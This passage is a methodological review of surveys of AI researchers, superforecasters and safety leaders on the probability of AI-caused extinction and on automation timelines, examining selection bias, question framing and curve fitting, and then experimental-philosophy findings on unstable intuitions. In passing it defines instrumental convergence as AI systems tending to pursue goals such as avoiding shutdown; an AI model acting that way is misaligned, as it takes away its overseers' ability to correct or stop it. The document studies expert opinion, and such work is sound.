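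Researchers could investigate this by asking the same questions of chemists or physicists, who are used to numbers but have no special knowledge of AI. If their median were also 5 per cent, it would be hard to argue that expertise in AI was responsible for the answer. A different median would show that belonging to the field makes a difference, but not that the AI researchers are right.

People who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median answer of 9 per cent on the extinction questions. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5 per cent both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already worried, and they don't claim that respondents who had thought more are better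 guides.

### Superforecasters, expert panels and safety leaders

The participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were chosen for different reasons. According to Grace and colleagues, they included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 people who studied existential risk in general. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters, 2 per cent among the nuclear and biological risk experts, 3 per cent among the AI experts, and 4.75 per cent among the general existential risk experts.

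The superforecasters may have given lower estimates because they did not know enough about AI, or the experts may have given higher ones because they were already inclined to worry when they chose their field. The nuclear and biological experts did not specialise in AI, yet their median was about five times that of the superforecasters. Studying one kind of catastrophe may lead people to expect others, or people who expect catastrophes may choose to study them. The groups were small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49 to 10 per cent, so the exact size of the gap between them and the superforecasters is uncertain.

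The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same participants repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The organisers question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and collect written reasons along with the numbers. Repeated rounds let researchers track changes in opinion, but they also favour people willing to keep answering questionnaires.

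The organisers defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They asked for the chance of one related to AI under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

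| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to advance, so two people who agree about how dangerous each scenario is can still give very different totals. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

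In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. The organisers also calculated how much of the total risk each person attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30 per cent in the slow one.

Superforecasters gave higher estimates than experts for smaller disasters. Asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster said 70 per cent, the median expert 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The low estimates of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 are therefore unlikely to come from a general habit of dismissing harm from AI. They may doubt that a serious accident or attack would grow into something that kills everyone.

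People who work on preventing such outcomes give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed the organisers to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same as the median AI Impacts found for most of its questions.

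The respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, been invited to the event, accepted, answered the survey and agreed to publication, and each step filtered the sample. One commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had selected guests partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of views, and had told them to read essays by central members of that cluster. The organisers replied that many guests had probably formed their views well before the event, but they accept that the sample probably leans towards people who already consider the risks serious.

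The table puts the groups side by side. The events differ, so the medians are not estimates of a single quantity.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI conference and journal authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10% |
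| Panel experts, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The safety leaders' question covered every cause and included disempowerment, so they would probably have given lower figures for extinction through AI alone. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10 per cent. Several also disagreed about what disempowerment means, and some did not count a future in which people had deliberately handed control to AIs that shared many of their values. Different definitions explain some of the gap between 5 and 25 per cent, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, given how the organisers and the guests had selected each other.

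### Estimates volunteered in public

Many people know expert opinion mainly through individuals who announce their "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who has put it at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who has said it is below 1 per cent.

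Nobody can calculate a response rate for public statements, because there is no list of people who could have made one. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent and rarely thinks about it has little reason to say so publicly. People with strong views have more reason to speak, and journalists have more reason to quote them. Very high and very low estimates are therefore likely to receive more attention than the number of people who hold them justifies. In the AI Impacts survey, only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25 per cent or more.

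Public estimates have some advantages over anonymous ones. People can ask Yampolskiy and LeCun for their reasons, check those reasons for errors, and later remind both men of what they said. But a government would learn almost nothing about what researchers in general think by averaging a hundred such statements.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, to explain why experts disagree so much. About 10 per cent replied. Of the 111 respondents, two-thirds were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through an AI safety fellowship programme.

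Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it, while almost everyone knew about basic machine learning methods. Most of these experts on building AI therefore knew little about a central argument for thinking it dangerous.

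People who knew AI safety ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

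The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The roughly ten safety researchers, who were both familiar with the ideas and very worried, may have produced part of that correlation. It would help to know whether the pattern holds among the academics alone. Scepticism can also cause unfamiliarity, since somebody who thinks the subject is confused has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

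Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rate the same statements before and after. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI. The fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of the readings. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor substitute for years of study.

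### Inside and outside the laboratories

Researchers' beliefs may also influence which employers they choose. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 of 182 people invited to discuss AI systems that do AI research. The 25 included seven people who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through their own contacts and recommendations from earlier participants.

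Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how close this automation was. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvements, while the academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

The participants offered several explanations. Company researchers said that they had seen progress first-hand and watched earlier objections turn out to be false. They also discussed these scenarios regularly at work, with encouragement from their leaders. One participant said that a person who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company participants mentioned that strong believers often leave universities to join companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies need investors and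 so have a motive to exaggerate what their systems will do.

The views of the companies' researchers deserve extra weight if those researchers know more, but partly reflect recruitment if people who already believed moved to the companies. All of the explanations could be true at once. Field and colleagues did not try to measure how much each contributes, and their sample was too small and too dependent on personal contacts to show it. The AI Impacts survey found no difference between the median answers of academics and industry researchers on extinction, but its "industry" group included far more than the few companies at the frontier, and the interviews covered a different subject.

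### Does worry lead to study, or study to worry?

A single survey cannot show whether researchers were worried about AI before they went into safety work or became worried afterwards. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 are seriously worried about a catastrophe. If 20 per cent of the worried researchers and 1 per cent of the others go into safety work, the safety field will have 290 people, 200 of them worried.

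In a second hypothetical case, worry has no influence on careers. The same number of people, 290, go into safety work, but only 29 are worried when they arrive. After studying the subject, 171 of the others become worried, which again makes 200 worried people out of 290. A survey of the safety field would find 69 per cent worried in either case.

In the first case, the 69 per cent results from career choices, and the original 10 per cent is the right figure for how many AI researchers are worried. In the second, many people became worried after looking closely at the subject. That is some evidence of danger, as long as they would have been less likely to change their minds if the danger were small. But a one-sided reading list or a group of like-minded colleagues might have persuaded them even if it were small.

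Selection can also leave a survey with too few worried people. Those who believe that AI research is likely to end in disaster may avoid or leave the field, and so be missing from a list of conference authors. People with careers and money invested in AI may also find it uncomfortable to conclude that their work is dangerous. The 2023 survey could therefore understate worry among people who understand the technology, even if everyone on its list had replied.

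To test whether worried people choose safety research or become worried after entering it, researchers could question students before they choose a specialism and again every year. If future safety researchers were already unusually worried as students, worry would be influencing who enters the field. If they began with much the same views as their classmates and became worried later, their studies or colleagues would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also question people who studied the arguments and left the field, because a survey of current safety staff misses people the arguments failed to convince.

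An experiment would be stronger evidence. When a course on AI safety has more applicants than places, the organisers could admit people by lottery and compare those admitted with those turned away a year later. Everyone in both groups would have been interested enough to apply, so that interest could not explain a difference between them. Giving some applicants the best sceptical writing instead would help show whether they were responding to good arguments or just absorbing whatever they read.

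The 2022 tournament is the closest thing so far to a long test of how exposure to opposing arguments affects forecasts. AI experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months, and their median estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of about eight. So the superforecasters' estimates can't be lower simply because they hadn't heard the case for concern.

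## How question wording changes the answers

Rewording a question can change people's answers a lot, whereas months of argument hardly changed the forecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format that should make no difference. Organisers can measure one by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the same sample. Any bias in who replied then affects every version alike, so a large gap between the groups must come from the questions.

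### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts has compared two ways of asking about AI timelines in its surveys since 2016. In 2023 the organisers asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the researchers who got this question estimated the number of years until the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while the other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

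A person who expects even odds in 20 years should write "20 years" in the first version and "50 per cent" beside the 20-year mark in the second. A reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw answers. In the first version, the median answer for even odds was 20 years. In the second, the median chance was 30 per cent at 20 years and reached 50 per cent at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers before comparing them and also found that the time to even odds doubled, from 17 years in the first version to 34 in the second.

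The effect was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears for narrower milestones. Researchers who estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50 per cent. Among those asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50 per cent, about 85 per cent named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. Respondents may take the organisers' numbers as a hint about what a sensible answer looks like, so that somebody who sees 10, 20 and 40 years spreads the probability over the whole span. Other forecasting projects face the same choice whenever they ask about a quantity. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) say that forecasters are usually asked for the probability of each range of values, and that the alternative is to ask for the values that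 match given probabilities.

### Every task and every occupation

The organisers asked other members of the 2023 sample about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. After combining both formats, Grace and colleagues found a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

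Occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of an occupation they couldn't do, so the date given for all occupations should not be much later than the date given for all tasks. Each researcher received only one of the two questions, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves.

The questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the first group read an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. This could explain a gap of decades only if many researchers thought a major disruption quite likely. The second group first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well have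 led them to forecast later dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which explanation is right. The organisers could find out by giving both groups the same introduction.

Articles that report a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one, which is for tasks rather than occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

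### Three versions of the extinction question

The medians for the three extinction questions look much steadier, but two of them seem inconsistent. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers' median estimate was 10 per cent when the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", but only 5 per cent when it was "future AI advances" in general. Losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so its probability should not be higher. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

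The doubling exaggerates a small difference in the answers. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once more than half of respondents say at least 10. The share who did so was 47 per cent on the general question and 51 per cent on the question about control. A difference of four percentage points could easily arise by chance with 1,321 answers to the first question and 661 to the second. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the general question, and the median stayed at 5 per cent. Either most researchers think that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or many gave the deadline little weight.

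### Percentages and "1 in X"

All of those questions asked for percentages. When researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute tried another format, they found the largest framing effect on record in this field, though in answers from the public rather than from AI experts or superforecasters.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the experiment to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers recruited several hundred people, whom Grace and colleagues describe as college graduates, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants' median estimates were a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5 per cent chance of extinction from any cause. Their estimate for AI fell between those of the superforecasters and the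 AI experts in the tournament.

The researchers then went back to the same people with eight or ten examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The new estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower than the earlier one of 2 per cent, or 1 in 50.

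The researchers changed two things at once, so the examples or the "1 in X" format could be responsible. Some readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected the examples. Another blamed the format, because people hear odds quoted for lotteries and percentages for elections. To this reader, 0.1 per cent feels like a low estimate of extinction risk and 1 in 1,000 like a high one.

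*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) supports that reaction, reporting that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey that a risk is small may therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. The paper also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which the list of examples required people to do.

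In a follow-up, the institute's researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest probability left on it. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or were trying to say that the risk was very low. If they meant only "very low", the figure of 1 in 30 million reflects the list more than the risk from AI. But the original 2 per cent may have been no better, since people with only a vague sense that something is unlikely still had to write down a percentage. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing extinction at perhaps 15 per cent.

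Asking about a very unlikely event may also change how likely people think it is. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* notes that people usually treat such an event as impossible, but give it far too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it.

### Do experts mean 5 per cent when they say it?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that this undermines the researchers' answers. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 per cent and felt obliged to give a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers of 10 per cent or more, and it would be strange if all of those were mistaken attempts to give a tiny number. And if seeing examples of rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, those who had thought most about AI's effects should have lower estimates than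 everyone else, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

The point about whole numbers assumes that people have a tiny number in mind but enter the wrong one. Members of the public could also have entered 0 or 1, but their median was 2 per cent, and it still fell sharply. Grace's argument from the high answers is stronger, because a researcher who says 30 per cent is hardly trying to express a negligible risk. The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is weaker, because worry may have led them to it.

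As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in both groups, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the risk estimates enormously.

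Grace also points out that even if the effect is widespread, nobody yet knows which format gives more reliable answers. Karger's team has begun to study this using rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the example of a rare event *raised* the estimate and made it more accurate. One guess is weak evidence, but researchers can use the same method to compare the accuracy of the formats. They would then have to assume that the format that works better for bee stings also works better for extinction.

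### From three answers to one curve

The way survey organisers process the answers can also affect a published date. Each researcher who answered a timing question in the AI Impacts survey gave only three points, such as a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. To get a probability for every year, the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves.

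The organisers used gamma distributions, a family of curves whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. Adamczewski explains that such a curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. The organisers chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which counts a miss of five percentage points the same near 99 per cent as near 50 per cent. The miss near 99 per cent is much more serious, because it can turn a small doubt into almost none. One researcher gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent.

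These curves fitted some individuals' answers poorly and so misrepresented them. Adamczewski replaced them with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and found that the combined result hardly changed.

The averaging mattered far more. For each year, the organisers had taken the mean of the respondents' probabilities. If seven people say 2 per cent for some year and three say 90 per cent, the mean is about 28 per cent, which none of them believes, and the median is 2 per cent. The real answers about occupations are split in much the same way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near zero and another near certainty.

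The table compares the organisers' method, as Adamczewski recalculated it, with Adamczewski's preferred one, which pools the questions about tasks and occupations and takes medians.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

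A minority of researchers think full automation is very unlikely even in the distant future, and their answers keep the mean probability low for centuries. The year 2843 therefore doesn't reflect a typical researcher's forecast. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are, so it produces a more confident curve. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly for a convenient mathematical property, but has "very low" confidence that it is the better choice.

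Pooling also hides the framing effects. The published date of 2047 for every task combines answers from researchers who named years, whose even-odds date was about 2040, and researchers who gave probabilities, whose even-odds date was about 2057. Adamczewski thinks the versions must be combined to get a usable result, but concedes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

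### A forecast of other people's answers

In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the repeated survey covered in the previous section, asked its members to predict how their fellow panelists would describe AI progress at the end of 2030. The organisers first reported the answers as the probability that each scenario would happen, and later corrected the description.

The share of a panel expected to call AI progress rapid can differ greatly from the chance that most of the panel will. Suppose one member sees a 30 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Another is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 30 per cent of panelists will call it rapid. If asked what share they expect, both should answer 30 per cent. But if the organisers had asked for the chance that most of the panel would call progress rapid,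 the first would have said 30 per cent and the second close to zero.

Organisers can have good reasons for asking about other people's views. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for how accurately they predicted each other's forecasts, to see whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. Those who were best at it gave lower estimates of catastrophe. The only mistake with the panel question was in how it was reported, and readers could not have spotted that without seeing the question.

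### Before and after an evening at Harvard

Framing experiments usually compare different people, but Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same people the same question twice in one evening. The event, at Harvard in March 2026, was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

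The organisers could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. These figures are the midpoints of answer ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 (61 per cent) chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

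Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. People also became more confident on average, especially the newcomers.

Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, comparing the hypothesis that people who changed their answers were more likely to move up than down with the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that answers rose during the evening, but it has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. No comparison group heard a sceptical speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

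The audience was already far more worried than the AI researchers of 2023, whose median answer to a very similar question was 5 per cent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who spend an evening on a book with that title are not a cross-section of the public. They also changed the question by telling respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main ways a disaster might be averted. And they replaced the blank box with seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", so a person who thought the chance was 4 per cent had to tick the same option as one who thought it was zero. Because the audience, assumption, format and year all differed, nobody can say how much each contributed to the tenfold gap.

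### When a number can still guide a decision

Anyone who wants to act on a survey can check whether a reasonable rewording of the question would shift the answer enough to change their decision. If it would, they cannot base the decision on that answer.

The 2023 survey doesn't help an official who needs to know whether machines will be able to do every task before 2050, because the date with even odds is about 2040 in one question format and 2057 in the other. But the median answers gave at least a 10 per cent chance within 50 years in all four versions of the question, whether it asked about tasks or occupations and whether it was framed in years or probabilities. That lower bound would be enough for someone deciding whether a fifty-year pension plan should allow for the possibility.

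Comparisons over time can also remain valid if the organisers keep the same mix of question versions. Grace and colleagues found that even the 2023 format that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until high-level machine intelligence, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The format therefore does not explain the shift towards earlier dates.

A ranking of groups holds only if changing the question format would move their estimates by similar amounts. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement imagined that asking for odds instead of percentages might cut superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. That would reduce the experts' 3 per cent to 0.0003 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to 0.00038 per cent, putting the superforecasters slightly above the experts.

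The median researcher put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent or more in every version of the question that AI Impacts tried, but every version asked for a percentage. A fifty-fold drop from 5 per cent would reach 1 in 1,000, which would matter if a decision depended on whether the risk exceeds that level. The public's estimates fell by a factor of 600,000. AI Impacts could find out how far researchers' estimates would move by giving a random part of its next sample the "1 in X" version, with and without the examples.

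## What experimental philosophy found about the stability of intuitions

Since 2001, philosophers have been running experiments on intuitions, which they call experimental philosophy. They give people short imaginary cases, like those philosophers use to test theories of knowledge or language, and check whether the answers depend on things that should make no difference, such as where a respondent's family comes from or the order of the cases.

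The method that experimental philosophers are testing is very old. *What Is Experimental Philosophy?* (Stich, 2015) gives an example from Plato's *Republic*. A man leaves his weapons with a friend, goes mad, and asks for them back. Socrates says nobody would think the friend ought to return them, and concludes that justice can't simply be telling the truth and paying one's debts. He assumes that everyone would give the same answer. Stich had long doubted that assumption, and decided to test it with some former students.

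### Three thought experiments

The first case is a Gettier-style counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that somebody has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has bought a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob has a good reason for his belief, but it is true only because Jill bought the Pontiac. Most philosophers judge that Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car.

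The second comes from Saul Kripke and concerns names. John has heard only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved a famous theorem about arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt really proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about Schmidt or the thief? On the descriptivist theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, so John is talking about Schmidt. On Kripke's causal-historical theory, people attach a name to someone and then pass it on from speaker to speaker, so John is talking about the thief, whatever John believes about him. Nearly all philosophers, including most of Kripke's opponents, share his intuition that John is talking about the thief.

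Keith Lehrer devised the third case, Truetemp, in 1990 as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. In a simplified version, a falling rock hits Charles on the head and rewires his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right. He doesn't know this has happened. One day he comes to believe that his room is at 71 degrees, and it is. His belief comes from a reliable process, so a reliabilist should say that he knows the temperature. Lehrer thought it clear that Charles doesn't.

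### Culture and social class

*Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001) reported the first results, mostly from undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The students chose whether the person in the story "really knows" or "only believes". The table shows how many chose "only believes". It includes two further cases, one about a zebra that could have been a disguised mule and one about medical evidence that a tobacco company could have faked.

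| Case | Western students | East Asian students | Students of South Asian descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettier (Jill's car) | 49 of 66 (74%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Truetemp, hit by a rock | 128 of 189 (68%) | 22 of 25 (88%) | |
| Truetemp, altered on the orders of community elders | 140 of 217 (65%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | |
| Truetemp, whole community altered | 8 of 10 (80%) | 21 of 31 (68%) | |
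| Zebra | 43 of 62 (69%) | | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Faked evidence | 59 of 66 (89%) | | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Weinberg and colleagues had predicted the East Asian answers. The psychologist Richard Nisbett had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. Bob's situation closely resembles ordinary knowledge, so Weinberg and colleagues expected East Asian students to be more likely to say that he knows. Nisbett also described East Asians as more concerned with community, so they expected the gap in the Truetemp case to close when Charles's community had approved the change or shared it, and they found no significant difference in those versions. They had no such theory about the students of South Asian descent, and at first set those students' answers aside.

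Weinberg and colleagues checked whether some students took "know" to mean "feel sure" by giving them a story about someone with a special feeling about how a coin will land. All eight East Asians and 59 of 61 Westerners said that he only believes it will land that way, so hardly anyone was using "know" in that sense.

They also surveyed adults on the street in New Brunswick, New Jersey. When asked whether a man at a zoo knows that an animal is a zebra or only believes it, 30 of the 34 people who had been to college chose "only believes", compared with 16 of the 24 who had not.

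Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, tested the Gödel case in English on 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Each student read two stories of this type and scored a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63, so about 57 and 32 per cent of their answers agreed with Kripke.

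The students also read two stories based on Kripke's Jonah case, in which nobody fits the description attached to a name. Machery and colleagues had expected a similar gap but found none. The two groups averaged 1.23 and 1.32. They suggest that the stories may have been too long and complicated, or that both groups were reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody. They also acknowledge that the two groups may have understood the Gödel question differently, since "Who is John talking about?" can mean whom John has in mind or whom the name stands for.

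### Order and personality

Even when intuitions differ between cultures, each person can still have a settled view. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested for a more worrying problem, that a person's judgement depends on what they have just read. Some students read the Truetemp case first. Others read it after a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor has learned from a leading journal that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas, or after a clear case of ignorance, in which a man has a feeling that his coin will land heads.

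The 220 students rated how much they agreed that Charles knows the temperature, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.8 when they read his story first, 2.4 when they read it after the chemist's story, and 3.2 when they read it after the coin story. Charles apparently seemed less knowledgeable when compared with a real expert and more knowledgeable when compared with a lucky guesser. Lehrer's book discusses ordinary examples of knowledge just before introducing Truetemp, so Lehrer may have unintentionally made readers less likely to agree that Charles knows the temperature.

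In 2009 Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely reported that extraverts were more likely than introverts to be compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if earlier events completely determine everything they do.

More reflective people were more likely to give the incompatibilist answer about free will. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reanalysed the answers of 1,614 people who had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Among people with the lowest score on the test, 42 per cent gave the incompatibilist answer, compared with 63 per cent of those with the highest.

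### From variation to distrust

These results gave rise to a general argument against relying on judgements about cases:

1. People's judgements about philosophical cases vary with factors that are irrelevant to whether the judgements are true, such as culture or the order of the cases.
2. A source of judgements that varies in this way is unreliable, or at least untrustworthy.
3. So judgements about philosophical cases should not carry the weight that philosophers give them.

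The second premise rests on the idea that if one group judges that Bob knows and another judges that he doesn't, they can't both be right. Stich points out that a philosopher who sides with one group then needs a "theory of error", an account of why the others are mistaken. Otherwise it is just a matter of luck which group the philosopher belongs to.

Weinberg and colleagues described this as a problem about rules for forming beliefs. Philosophers use some method to derive rules about what people ought to believe from intuitions about cases. The same method would produce different rules if applied to a different culture's intuitions. A relativist might accept that each group has its own rules, but then the right way to form beliefs would differ between rich and poor, which Weinberg and colleagues consider preposterous. They claimed to have shown that philosophers could no longer assume that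 different groups' intuitions lead to the same rules, but not to have proved that they lead to different ones.

Some philosophers reply that people who answer differently have different concepts of knowledge, and so aren't really disagreeing. Horvath doubts that disagreement about a few odd cases is enough to show this. The reply also explains order effects poorly, because reading about a coin toss doesn't change a person's concept of knowledge.

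Another reply is that people fill in questionnaires quickly and would give better answers if they reflected. Kneer and colleagues tested this with four cases, including a Gettier case and the Gödel case. They tried making people wait, paying them, asking for reasons, and priming them to think analytically. According to Knobe, none of these measures affected the answers. This counts against the idea that a little more care would change the results, although none of the measures amounts to years of study. (Philosophers who deny that they rely on intuitions at all, such as Cappelen, reject the argument for a different reason.)

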